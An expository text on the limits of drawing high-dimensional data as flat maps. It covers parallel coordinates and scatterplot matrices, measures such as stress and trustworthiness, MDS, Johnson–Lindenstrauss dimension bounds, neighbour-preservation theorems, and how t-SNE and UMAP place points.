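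**Parallel coordinates** use position to show every variable. Each variable has its own vertical axis, placed beside the others, and each data point becomes a zigzag line that crosses every axis at the point's value for that variable. Similar points produce similar lines. *Visual analytics for concept exploration in subspaces of patient groups* (Hund, Böhm and colleagues, 2016) describes the technique as effective for moderate numbers of dimensions. Relationships are easiest to see between neighbouring axes, and with 50 variables only 49 of the 1,225 pairs are neighbours in any one ordering. With 768 variables on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the axes would be 2.5 pixels apart, and the lines for half a million paragraphs would merge into a solid block. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020)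 lists overlap and clutter among the continuing problems of displays for high-dimensional data.

**A scatterplot matrix** is a grid of small plots, one for each pair of variables. For $n$ variables it needs $n(n-1)/2$ plots, which comes to 294,528 for the 768 coordinates of the Wikipedia vectors. At five seconds per plot, looking through them all would take about 409 hours.

Even someone who looked at every plot in a scatterplot matrix could miss a pattern involving three variables. Suppose equal numbers of patients have the results (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) on three tests. Any two of the tests look unrelated, because all four combinations of their results are equally common. But any two results determine the third. The scatterplot matrix would look the same if all three tests were unrelated.

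**Animated tours** show a film of flat projections, as though the viewer were rotating the point cloud through all its dimensions. This works well for a handful of variables, but in high dimensions most views show almost nothing of interest. A random flat view of $d$-dimensional data shrinks a given distance to about $\sqrt{2/d}$ of its length. In the earlier example, two kinds of item have centres 20 units apart in 300 dimensions, with noise of 1 unit in every coordinate. A typical view would show the centres about 14 units apart if the data had four dimensions, but with 300 it shows them only 1.6 units apart, so the two groups overlap. Only about one random view in 440 would separate the centres by as much as 4 units.

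A program can search for informative views instead. Cleveland and McGill thought projections chosen this way were more useful than faces, but they added that combining several projections in one's head is a complex mental task. The viewer also depends on the program's criterion for an interesting view.

**Three-dimensional and immersive displays** add one more axis. *Immersive Analytics* (Skarbez, Polys and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 16 people planned the paths of oil wells, both at a desktop computer with a stereoscopic screen and in a room with images projected around them. Fifteen of the 16 worked faster in the room, and people found more correct solutions there. But most data, unlike rock formations, are not three-dimensional. In the Wikipedia vectors, the first two principal components carry 6.6% of the variance, and a third could add at most 3.3%, because no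 component carries more variance than the ones before it. An extra axis can also make a graph harder to read. When 128 undergraduates answered questions about graphs of interacting variables, static 3D graphs made them worse at detecting even the simple effect of a single variable.

Another approach is to show only a few of the original variables at a time. This can work because, as Hund and colleagues note, the patients in some groups resemble one another only on certain variables, and irrelevant measurements hide the resemblance. But 50 variables have about a thousand trillion possible subsets, so a program must choose which to show. Such programs tend to return a great many overlapping groups of patients. SubVIS, a tool Hund and colleagues built for exploring these groups, gives an overview by using dimensionality reduction to draw each group as a dot on a flat map.

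### Seeing clusters

People read a map mainly by grouping its dots. De Bodt and colleagues explain this with two principles from Gestalt psychology, the study of how people organise what they see into wholes. People perceive objects that are close together as similar (the principle of proximity) and objects in separate areas as distinct (the principle of common region). They do this without training or effort, which makes maps quick to read but also makes false impressions hard to dismiss.

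People can see patterns in dots placed at random. If someone scatters 100 dots at random over a square divided into 100 equal cells, about 37 cells will be empty and about eight will contain three or more dots. People see the crowded cells as clusters and the empty ones as gaps. Dots spread evenly, one to a cell, might look more random to many people, but chance would almost never produce that arrangement.

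The way a display represents values can also affect which groups people see. Cleveland and McGill discussed a map that used shading to show the murder rate in each American state. New England stood out as a cluster, while five states of the Deep South did not, although rates varied about as much within each region. People seem to distinguish dark shades more easily than light ones, so differences of similar size were more visible in the darker Southern states.

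People also miss real shapes when they are looking for something else. Boger and Franconeri describe an earlier experiment in which viewers searched for patterns among the blue points of a scatterplot while the green points formed a conspicuous dinosaur. 93% of viewers missed the dinosaur when they had one second to look, and 61% missed it when they had 2.5 seconds.

The statistician John Tukey called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated", and de Bodt and colleagues agree. They report that maps have revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers and helped researchers catch duplicated samples and wrong labels. Each of these findings could be checked against the original data. A map can suggest useful ideas even if some of its clusters aren't real.

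### How people judge maps

Lewis and colleagues (2012) studied how people judge maps made by dimensionality reduction. Experts agreed reasonably well about which maps were good, while novices mostly disagreed with one another. The experts' agreement doesn't show that they were right, since they may have learned to like the same features.

Xia and colleagues (2021) measured how well people performed with different dimensionality reduction methods and found that the best method depends on the task. People identified clusters best on t-SNE and UMAP maps, but linear methods, the family that includes principal component analysis, were better for comparing how densely the points were packed. Users would therefore need to know what each method preserves to choose well, but Morariu and colleagues (2023) observed that people often treat the methods as black boxes and pick whichever map looks best.

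Doh and colleagues (2025) found that people often prefer maps on which the known classes form separate clumps. This preference can mislead them when the classes overlap in the original data, because a map that shows the overlap correctly will look worse than one that exaggerates the gaps. Anyone who tries several methods and keeps the most attractive map will then tend to choose one that exaggerates them.

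### Reasoning about dimensions nobody can see

People can understand spaces with more than three dimensions even though they can see only three. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces of $n$ dimensions, and even about spaces with infinitely many. The derivation of distance concentration, for example, holds in any number of dimensions, and readers can follow it without picturing a 1,000-dimensional sphere.

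They do this without exceeding the limits that Halford and colleagues measured. The derivation used two points, their inner product and the number $d$. A single symbol, $x$, stood for all thousand coordinates of a point, so there were only a few things to keep in mind at once. Words can compress information similarly, as when "carrot cake" stands for a whole recipe.

However, the symbols worked so well because whatever is true of one coordinate of a random point on a sphere is true of all the others. This does not hold for the coordinates of a trained model's embedding vectors, and no one has a short formula for where the paragraphs about mathematics lie. People can reason about a thousand dimensions when a few symbols capture the structure, but writing a thousand separate facts in symbols does not reduce the number they have to consider.

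Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a model made entirely of readable rules. A rule with three conditions, such as $x_1 > 5$, $x_2 < 6$ and $x_3 > 10$, is easy to follow. With 50 conditions, each is still clear, but hardly anyone could make sense of the whole rule. They suggest grouping conditions into broader concepts. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are an object's width and length and $x_2$ is its weight, the three conditions become "a large, light object". This is easier to think about, but it no longer specifies exactly which objects the rule covers.

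## What it means to preserve structure, and the limits on every flat map

The t-SNE map of the Simple English Wikipedia shows topics clearly but loses about three-quarters of each paragraph's nearest neighbours. Whether it preserves the structure of the data depends on which of at least five meanings of "structure" is used, since a map can preserve structure in one sense but not in another.

### Five kinds of structure

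A map preserves **distances** if every distance on it is the same multiple of the corresponding distance in the data, as on a street plan. It preserves the **order of distances** if, whenever one pair of points is further apart than another in the data, it is also further apart on the map. Suppose a map moves three points on a line from 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 1 and 10. The distances between them change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 9 and 10, so the map preserves their order but not their proportions.

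A map preserves **neighbours** if the points nearest to each point in the data are also nearest to it on the map. Larger distances don't matter. Suppose A and B are 1 unit apart, C and D are 2 units apart, and the two pairs are far from each other. A map that puts A and B 2 units apart and C and D 1 unit apart gets the order of distances wrong, but every point still has the right nearest neighbour.

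A map preserves **clusters** if separate groups of points in the data appear as separate groups of dots. Shuffling the dots within each group would keep the clusters but change which dots are neighbours. A map can also preserve neighbours but lose clusters. If a cluster of 100 points consists of 50 close pairs, a map could scatter the pairs across the page and still keep every dot beside its nearest neighbour.

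A shape's **topology** consists of the properties that stretching and bending don't change, such as how many separate pieces it has and whether it contains loops or holes. Cutting the shape or gluing parts together can change them. Squashing a circle of points into a thin hairpin preserves the loop but makes points from opposite sides neighbours. Cutting the circle and straightening it removes the loop, although only the points beside the cut lose neighbours.

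The Earth's surface has the same problem, even though it is only two-dimensional, because it closes up on itself. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any flat map without cuts must put two places on exactly opposite sides of the globe on the same spot. Mapmakers avoid this by cutting the globe, usually down the Pacific.

### Measures of what survives

The oldest measure of distance preservation is stress. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the data and $\delta_{ij}$ their distance on the map. Raw stress is the sum of $(d_{ij}-\delta_{ij})^2$ over all pairs, and the version in widest use is

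$$\text{normalised stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum (d_{ij}-\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2}}$$

A value of zero means that the map is perfect. Despite its name, normalised stress changes with the size of the map. The map with points at 0, 1 and 10 has a normalised stress of 2.65, but shrinking it to 27% of its size lowers that to 0.24.

In *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) used three maps of a well-known iris flower dataset, including one that was a random scatter of dots, to demonstrate the problem. By resizing the maps, they produced all six possible rankings, including some that put the random scatter first. They propose resizing each map to minimize its stress before comparing it with others.

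Stress is hard to interpret even then. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, ask what a stress of 0.2 means, and the answer depends on the data. If the data fill a flat disc, dots placed at random in a disc and scaled to minimize stress have a stress of about 0.57. If the data points are all equally far apart, the same random dots score better, with a stress of about 0.42, even though no flat map can represent such data.

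Another common measure is the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. Resizing the map does not change this correlation. If it is calculated from the ranks of the distances, it tests only their order, so the map with points at 0, 1 and 10 gets a perfect score of 1.

Stress and correlation mostly reflect the larger distances. Ten thousand points form about 50 million pairs. At most 100,000 of these, or 0.2%, consist of a point and one of its ten nearest neighbours, so a map could misplace all of them and hardly change either measure.

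Neighbour recall looks only at these close pairs. If $N_i$ is the set of the $k$ points nearest to point $i$ in the data and $M_i$ the set of the $k$ nearest on the map, then

$$\text{neighbour recall}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N_i\cap M_i|}{k}$$

Both sets have $k$ members, so each true neighbour missing from the map is replaced by exactly one false neighbour. Neighbour recall treats all false neighbours the same, however far away they are in the original data. When $k = 10$, the eleventh-nearest point counts the same as the furthest point in the dataset.

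Trustworthiness and continuity take this into account. Smelser and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a measure of false neighbours and continuity as a measure of missing ones. Let $F_i$ be the false neighbours of point $i$, and let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of point $j$ when all points are in order of their distance from $i$ in the data. Then

$$\text{trustworthiness}=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in F_i}(r_{ij}-k)$$

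Continuity uses the same formula, but with missing neighbours instead of false ones and ranks on the map instead of ranks in the data.

A map can score high on trustworthiness even if every neighbour it shows is wrong. Suppose that on a map of the 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, the ten dots nearest to each dot were all false neighbours, but were drawn at random from the nearest 1% of paragraphs in the data. The map would still score 0.995. A completely random scatter would score about 0.5 rather than 0, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks.

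The silhouette score measures clusters by comparing each dot's distance from dots with the same label with its distance from dots with other labels. To measure topology, researchers can use persistent homology, which records the loops and holes that appear and disappear as they connect points over increasing distances.

### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) dates from the 1950s and 1960s and is designed to preserve distances directly. Its standard form, metric MDS, looks for the arrangement of dots with the lowest stress. It works as if a spring joined every pair of dots, with a natural length equal to their distance in the data. The springs push apart dots that are too close and pull together dots that are too far apart, until the arrangement settles. A different starting arrangement can lead to a different map.

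For example, if four points are all 1 unit apart, MDS draws them as a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21. Every distance is distorted, but no other flat arrangement has lower stress.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) has several variants. Classical MDS gives the same map as principal component analysis when the distances are straight-line (Euclidean) distances. Non-metric MDS is designed to preserve only the order of the distances, and Sammon's mapping gives short distances more weight.

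In De Bodt and colleagues' comparison of methods on four datasets, metric MDS and principal component analysis had the highest correlation between distances in the data and on the map, while t-SNE had the highest neighbour recall. Yet the MDS map of Wikipedia showed no useful structure, because the distances between paragraphs are all similar and two dimensions have no room for so many nearly equal distances. The MDS map of human genotypes was a disc in which the populations were only weakly separated. MDS did better on the mouse brain cells, where it clearly showed the three major classes. Preserving distances as well as possible is therefore useful only when the large distances reflect structure that readers want to see.

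### How many dimensions distances need

In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved a lemma about how far anyone can reduce the number of dimensions while keeping every distance nearly right. In a later version by Sanjoy Dasgupta and Anupam Gupta, it applies to any $n$ points and any error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

$$k\ge\frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}$$

then there is a map $f$ into $k$ dimensions such that, for every pair of points,

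$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2\le\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2$$

The proof uses random projection, which records each point's coordinates along $k$ randomly chosen directions and rescales them so that squared distances are right on average. Each projected squared distance is a sum of $k$ random contributions, whose errors tend to average out when $k$ is large. For the $k$ in the formula, the chance that a particular pair has an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/n^2$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one pair fails is below 1. Some choice of directions must therefore work for all pairs at once.

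The number of dimensions in the original data does not appear in the formula, and $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. This makes the lemma useful for speeding up computations on high-dimensional data, but two dimensions are far too few for its guarantee to apply. For 10,000 points, the formula gives about 7,900 dimensions at an error of 10% and 440 at 50%. These errors are in squared distances, so at 10% the distances themselves are off by about 5%, and at 50% they may be up to 29% too short or 22% too long.

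The vectors for the Wikipedia paragraphs have only 768 dimensions, but the formula gives about 11,200 at 10% error. Even at 50% error, it gives about 630.

The lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough, and for some datasets no method can manage with far fewer. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proves that, as long as $\varepsilon$ is not too close to zero, there are sets of $n$ points for which every map with this accuracy needs at least a constant times $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. This holds for maps that bend and twist the data in any way, as well as for projections.

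Their proof is a counting argument. They constructed an enormous family of datasets, each with one point on every axis and many more points that each combine a different selection of axes. If a map keeps all the distances accurate, someone with only the map can work out which axes each point combines and so reconstruct the dataset. But a map in few dimensions can be written in few bits, and there are too few such maps for every dataset in the family to have its own.

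When $\varepsilon$ is close to $1/\sqrt n$, a small gap remained between the number of dimensions known to be sufficient and the number known to be necessary. Jain (2026) closed it in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* by proving that a number of dimensions proportional to $\ln(2+\varepsilon^2n)/\varepsilon^2$ is always enough. An unsuccessful attempt with one AI model had led Jain to a better formulation of the problem, and a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then found the construction that the proof depends on. This construction repeatedly halves the number of dimensions while keeping the total error small.

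These lower bounds concern the hardest datasets. Points on a flat sheet need only two dimensions, however many of them there are.

School geometry shows how much a flat map must distort points that are all equally far apart. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d+1$ such points, so the plane has room for three. A fourth does not fit because any four dots on a page include three that form an angle of at least 90°. If the dots are the corners of a quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360°, so at least one is 90° or more. If one dot lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360°, so at least one is 120° or more. By Pythagoras's theorem, the side opposite an angle of 90° or more is at least $\sqrt2$ times as long as the shorter of the other two sides, so some distance among the four dots is at least 41% longer than another.

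More dots take up more room on a page, so the largest distance between them grows relative to the smallest. Among 10,000 dots on a page, the largest distance is always at least 99 times the smallest. Among 10,000 random points on a sphere in 768 dimensions, it is only about 1.2 times the smallest.

### Why neighbours don't always fit either

Many map users would accept wrong distances as long as the neighbours were right. Suppose a map puts every pair of neighbours less than some distance $r$ apart and every other pair at least $r$ apart. A reader could then identify every pair of neighbours with a ruler.

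No flat map can place all neighbours less than $r$ apart and all other pairs at least $r$ apart if some point has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. The six dots must all lie less than $r$ from the central dot. Lines from the centre to the six dots divide 360° into six angles, so at least one angle is 60° or less. In the triangle formed by the centre and the two dots on either side of that angle, the side opposite the angle is no longer than the longer of the other two sides, so the two dots are less than $r$ apart. But they are not neighbours, so they should be at least $r$ apart. Five such neighbours would fit on a flat map, at the corners of a regular pentagon, and 12 would fit in three dimensions.

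A similar argument works without a fixed $r$. Six 60° wedges cover the page around any dot. Within a wedge, only the five dots closest to the central dot can have it among their five nearest neighbours, because any dot further out is nearer to those five than to the central dot. Leaving ties aside, a dot on a flat map can therefore appear on at most 30 lists of five nearest neighbours. A hub in high-dimensional data can appear on far more, and any flat map must then drop it from some of them.

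Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, developed a general theory of this problem. They represent a dataset as a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points with links between neighbours. A map $\alpha$-preserves the graph if there is a distance $r$ such that

- neighbours are less than $r$ apart on the map, and
- points that are not neighbours are at least $\alpha r$ apart.

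At $\alpha=1$, this is the ruler test. With $\alpha$ below 1, the requirement is looser. At $\alpha=0.5$, for example, a pair of non-neighbours may be half as far apart as some pairs of neighbours. With $\alpha$ above 1, there must be a clear gap between the distances for neighbours and those for non-neighbours. Larger distances can change in any way, so this is a much weaker requirement than the one in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

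Snoeck and colleagues proved that almost all graphs nevertheless need a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of $n$, just as preserving distances accurately does. Their theorem covers every space in which distances obey the triangle inequality, including strongly curved ones. They define the dimension of a space as the smallest whole number $d$ such that any ball can be covered by $2^d$ balls of half its radius. By this definition the plane has dimension 3, because covering a disc takes at least seven discs of half its radius.

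The proof relies on two properties of typical graphs. First, any two points are either neighbours or have a neighbour in common, so the map must place all the points within $2r$ of one another. Second, no more than $2\sqrt n$ points are all neighbours of each other. Because only points that are all neighbours can share a very small ball, the map must fit at least $\sqrt n/2$ separate small balls into a confined space, which takes many dimensions if $n$ is large enough.

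### How strong the theorems are at realistic sizes

For almost all graphs with more than about 80 points, Snoeck and colleagues give the explicit bound

$$\text{dimension}\ge\frac{\ln n-2\ln 2}{2\ln(8/\alpha)}$$

With 10,000 points and $\alpha=1$, this bound is 1.9. The plane counts as three-dimensional here, so the bound doesn't rule out a flat map. It exceeds 3 only with more than 1,048,576 points, and each further dimension takes 64 times as many. The theorem proves that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for typical graphs of every size, but it proves little about a dataset of 10,000 points.

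Their other theorems give very different values at this size:

| Graphs with 10,000 points | Kind of space | $\alpha$ | Minimum dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all graphs | any | 1 | 1.9 |
| Almost all graphs with ten neighbours per point | any | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ten equal clusters, with links between 90% of pairs within a cluster and 10% of pairs in different clusters | any | 1 | 1.2 |
| Clusters with links between all their members, and random links between clusters | any | 1.5 | 3.3 |
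| Almost all graphs | Euclidean | 1 | 666 |

As links within clusters become more common and links between them rarer, the bound for clusters depends less on the number of points and more on the number of clusters. But when $\alpha$ is above 1, every point in a cluster needs its own space, however distinct the clusters are. Two members of the same cluster usually have different neighbours in other clusters. Some third point must then be within $r$ of one member and at least $\alpha r$ from the other, so the two members must be more than $(\alpha-1)r$ apart. The resulting bound of 3.3 rules out a flat map.

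The value of 666 comes from the bound $n/15-1/4$, which is for ordinary Euclidean space, the kind in which people draw maps. But it concerns typical graphs among all possible graphs. In a typical graph, whether two points are linked is as random as a coin toss, so each point has about 5,000 neighbours. Someone drawing a map of 10,000 cells usually considers only about ten neighbours of each cell.

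Snoeck and colleagues showed that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\ln n$ is enough for graphs with only $k$ neighbours per point. But the constant in their explicit formula is so large that ten neighbours and 10,000 points give more than 170,000 dimensions, when 9,999 are always enough at $\alpha=1$. For realistic graphs of this size, the theorems therefore leave open almost the whole range between a flat map and 9,999 dimensions.

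The argument about six neighbours settles more of these cases, because a single point of that kind makes an exact flat map impossible. Such points would be common if each point's ten neighbours were chosen at random. They are rarer in real data, where a point's neighbours are more often neighbours of one another.

None of these results limits how many neighbours a flat map can get right. A map might fail the ruler test at one point and be correct everywhere else. Snoeck and colleagues list this as an open question. De Bodt and colleagues point out that usually nobody knows the best score any map of a given dataset could achieve, so there may be a flat map of Wikipedia that keeps more neighbours than the t-SNE one.

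### False neighbours and missing neighbours

When data have more intrinsic dimensions than a map, the map must have false neighbours, missing neighbours or both. *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* (Lui, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for data that cover every point of a smooth surface of any dimension. To have no missing neighbours at small scales, a map must be continuous, meaning that it never tears the surface. To have no false neighbours either, it must also never put two different points in the same place. A standard theorem of topology shows that no continuous map to a lower dimension can keep all the points separate.

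A flat map that never tears neighbours apart has to place other points on top of each other, and this overlap grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose 10,000 points evenly fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, and count any two points less than 0.5 apart as neighbours. The point at the centre then has about ten neighbours, because a ball of radius 0.5 has 1/1,024 of the volume. Projecting the ball onto a flat disc keeps all ten within 0.5 of the central point, but about 7,600 other points also land there.

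Looking at a smaller area helps only a little. The dots at the centre of the disc come from an eight-dimensional ball of points, and only $(1/2)^8$ of these, or one in 256, are true neighbours. Lui and colleagues proved that every continuous map with a limit on how much it stretches distances has at least one such bad spot, where the share of true neighbours falls exponentially with the number of dimensions removed. Their theorem uses the intrinsic dimension, and using the ambient dimension would make the problem look much worse than it is.

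A map can avoid piling points together by tearing the data, which separates some true neighbours. It can then place other true neighbours close together with fewer false ones between them.

### A limit on any map of random points

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, show a limit on every map of one kind of data, whether or not the map tears. The data are random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, with at most $2^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. All pairs of these points are almost certainly at least 0.2 apart, but any map on a page of limited size must put most of the points right beside one that was not close to them in the data.

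To prove this, suppose a square map of 10,000 dots is divided into 400 boxes, 20 along each side. At most 400 dots can have a box to themselves, so at least 9,600 share a box with another dot. Two dots in the same box are at most about 7% of the map's width apart. If the data have 768 dimensions, the points they represent are at least about 1.27 apart on the sphere, where the average distance is 1.41. With more points the boxes can be smaller, so most dots end up even closer to a dot whose point is far away in the data.

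This is less damaging than it may sound, because the points in this example have no close neighbors for the map to misplace. Li and Mossel's result doesn't rule out a map on which each dot's nearest neighbor always represents the nearest of these distant points. But a reader can't conclude from two nearby dots on such a map that the points are similar. Real data usually contains some close pairs, and the counting argument alone doesn't determine whether a map puts them together.

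### When flat maps work

Flat maps can work very well when the data have low intrinsic dimension, as points on a flat sheet do. Even if the sheet is rolled into a spiral, a method that measures distances along the sheet can unroll it. Neighbouring points stay close together, although the straight-line distances between points change. Noise makes this harder because it can create false links between layers of the spiral.

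The brain organoid data that de Bodt and colleagues used are nearly one-dimensional. Researchers sampled the organoids at ages from 0 to 120 days, and the cells' gene activity changes gradually as they develop. Laplacian eigenmaps, which calculates coordinates from the links between neighbours, recovered this development as its first coordinate. A person can read such a progression from a map even though the data cover tens of thousands of genes. But almost none of the datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined were this simple.

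Flat maps can also show well-separated clusters when only the grouping matters. Suppose every point is a neighbour of all the points in its own cluster and of none outside it. Snoeck and colleagues point out that a map can then meet their requirement for any $\alpha$ by placing all the points in each cluster at the same position on a line, with a different position for each cluster. This map loses all the differences within a cluster, which the neighbour graph did not record either.

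Li and Mossel describe an example in which a flat map can preserve clusters but not neighbours. They remove a thin band around the equator of their high-dimensional sphere, which leaves two separate caps of random points. A flat map can easily draw the caps as two clusters. But within each cap the points are still nearly equally far apart and the counting argument still applies, so most dots would sit beside a point that was far away in the data.

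Sometimes a map doesn't show clusters that its users expected, such as one for each digit in a collection of handwritten numerals. Either the drawing has lost the clusters or they were never in the data. Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference for methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which first link each point to its neighbours and then draw the links. Before drawing the map, they calculate how much of each point's total link strength goes to points with the same label, and how many of the points with that label it links to. If the links mostly join points with different labels, no drawing of those links can be expected to show the clusters. The user can then try linking each point to more or fewer neighbours, or consider whether the labels correspond to groups in the data.

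## How t-SNE and UMAP draw maps, and how those maps mislead

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008, improving on a method that Hinton and Sam Roweis had introduced in 2002. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) followed in 2018. Both are neighbour-embedding methods, which place points so that near neighbours stay near and largely ignore larger distances. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are distinct enough in the data, but also that nobody can tell from a t-SNE map how distinct the clusters in the data are.

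### From distances to affinities

t-SNE first converts distances into affinities, which are large for close pairs of points and almost zero for distant ones. The affinity of point $i$ for point $j$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The numerator is a bell curve centred on point $i$, and the denominator makes each point's affinities add up to 1. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. Suppose there are only three other points, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from point $i$. Its affinities for them are 81%, 18% and 1% with a bandwidth of 1, and 49%, 33% and 18% with a bandwidth of 2.

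Users don't choose the bandwidths themselves. They choose a single number, the perplexity, and the program adjusts every $\sigma_i$ until

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\ne i}p_{j|i}\ln p_{j|i}\Big)=\text{perplexity}$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that receive a substantial share of a point's affinity. A point that divided its affinity equally among 30 others would have a perplexity of exactly 30. In the example with three points, perplexity is 1.7 for the narrower bandwidth and 2.8 for the wider one. A common setting for real data is 30.

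Bandwidths are wider for points in sparse regions than in crowded ones, so all points have about the same number of effective neighbours. The affinities therefore contain little information about how tightly packed each region was, and the size of a clump on the map is a poor guide to how widely its points are spread in the data.

Point $i$ may have a high affinity for $j$ while $j$, which has closer neighbours, has a low affinity for $i$. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points $n$:

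$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

These values add up to 1 over all pairs, counting each pair once in each direction.

### Affinities on the map

The dots on the map have affinities too, but with a different curve. If $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the positions of two dots, then

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\left(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The curve is a Student's t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE. It falls much more slowly than a bell curve, which the 2002 method also used for the map. Affinity drops to a thousandth of its maximum at a distance of 2.6 on the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$, and at 31.6 on the t-distribution. Points that are moderately far apart in the data can therefore be very far apart on the map.

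The map needs the extra room because a page has less space than the data did. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) illustrate this "crowding problem" with ten well-separated clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far from one another. When they arranged flat drawings of the clusters to match the original distances as well as possible, the drawings formed a ring with a radius of 4.4. Each drawing was about 7.3 across, so they overlapped, because the ring had room for only about four. t-SNE had to exaggerate the distances between the clusters to draw all ten separately.

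t-SNE scores a map by how far its affinities differ from those of the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The sum is zero if the two sets of affinities match exactly, and otherwise positive. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, point out that it weights the two kinds of mistake unequally. A pair with an affinity of 0.01 in the data and 0.001 on the map adds 0.023 to the sum. If the two values are swapped, the pair subtracts 0.0023. Separating true neighbours therefore raises the sum directly, while showing false neighbours raises it only indirectly, because map affinities must add up to 1 and any that go to false neighbours are no longer available for true ones.

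### How the dots move

There is no formula for the map with the lowest divergence. The program starts from some arrangement of dots and repeatedly moves each one a short way in the direction that lowers the divergence fastest. For dot $i$, that direction is

$$4\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{p_{ij}-q_{ij}}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}\,(y_j-y_i)$$

Two dots move towards each other if the pair's affinity is higher in the data than on the map, and apart if it is lower. The difference $p_{ij}-q_{ij}$ splits the sum into an attraction, which is strong only between neighbours in the data, and a repulsion between all dots. The dots settle towards a balance between the two forces, much as a physical system does.

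The denominator makes the force weak when two dots are far apart. If a dot starts on the wrong side of the map, its true neighbours may therefore pull it only weakly, while the dots in between push it away. To reduce this problem, programs use **early exaggeration**, which multiplies the attraction by a constant at the start. According to *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017), the usual factor is 12 for the first several hundred steps. Neighbours then gather into tight clumps before repulsion spreads them out. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) calls this phase indispensable, especially when the dots start from random positions.

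### How UMAP differs

Like t-SNE, UMAP links each point to its near neighbours and then balances attraction against repulsion. It has its own formulas for the affinities and the score, but de Bodt and colleagues report that the choice of affinities in the data makes little difference. UMAP's attraction is stronger relative to its repulsion than t-SNE's, and this matters more.

Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, traced this to the way UMAP saves time. It calculates the repulsion on each dot from only a small random sample of the others, which greatly reduces the total repulsion. They found that increasing the attraction in t-SNE produces maps like UMAP's. Increasing it further produces maps like those of ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks, and eventually like those of Laplacian eigenmaps.

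Böhm and colleagues describe a trade-off along this range. Strong attraction shows continuous change better, while strong repulsion shows separate clusters better and keeps more of each point's nearest neighbours. This fits the Wikipedia maps, where t-SNE kept far more neighbours than UMAP.

Strong attraction also makes each clump more compact, which leaves more white space around it. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* shows this with a map of a million handwritten digits. Multiplying the attraction by 12 during the last 250 of 1,000 steps made the clusters in the same data easier to tell apart. The width of the gaps therefore depends partly on the settings, so UMAP's wider gaps are not evidence that it has found sharper divisions.

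### What starting positions and settings change

The dots can balance in many arrangements, and their starting positions determine which one the program reaches. When Li and Mossel ran t-SNE from random starting positions on 1,000 points from a circle, the map was a curve with two loose ends, though other settings would have produced a closed loop.

Such cuts may not even worsen the score. Calder and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the data and the map are both one-dimensional and the number of points grows without limit. They proved that there is one smooth best map and that infinitely many maps with cuts score equally well.

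Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, argue that data spread symmetrically around a centre have infinitely many balanced arrangements on the map, including some with clusters that are not in the data. Their proof relies on two conjectures, and some of these arrangements may be unstable, in which case t-SNE would be unlikely to settle on them. They also confirmed an observation by Yang and colleagues (2021) that a map with a lower divergence can show clusters less well. Running t-SNE many times and keeping the map with the lowest divergence is therefore not a reliable way to find the best picture.

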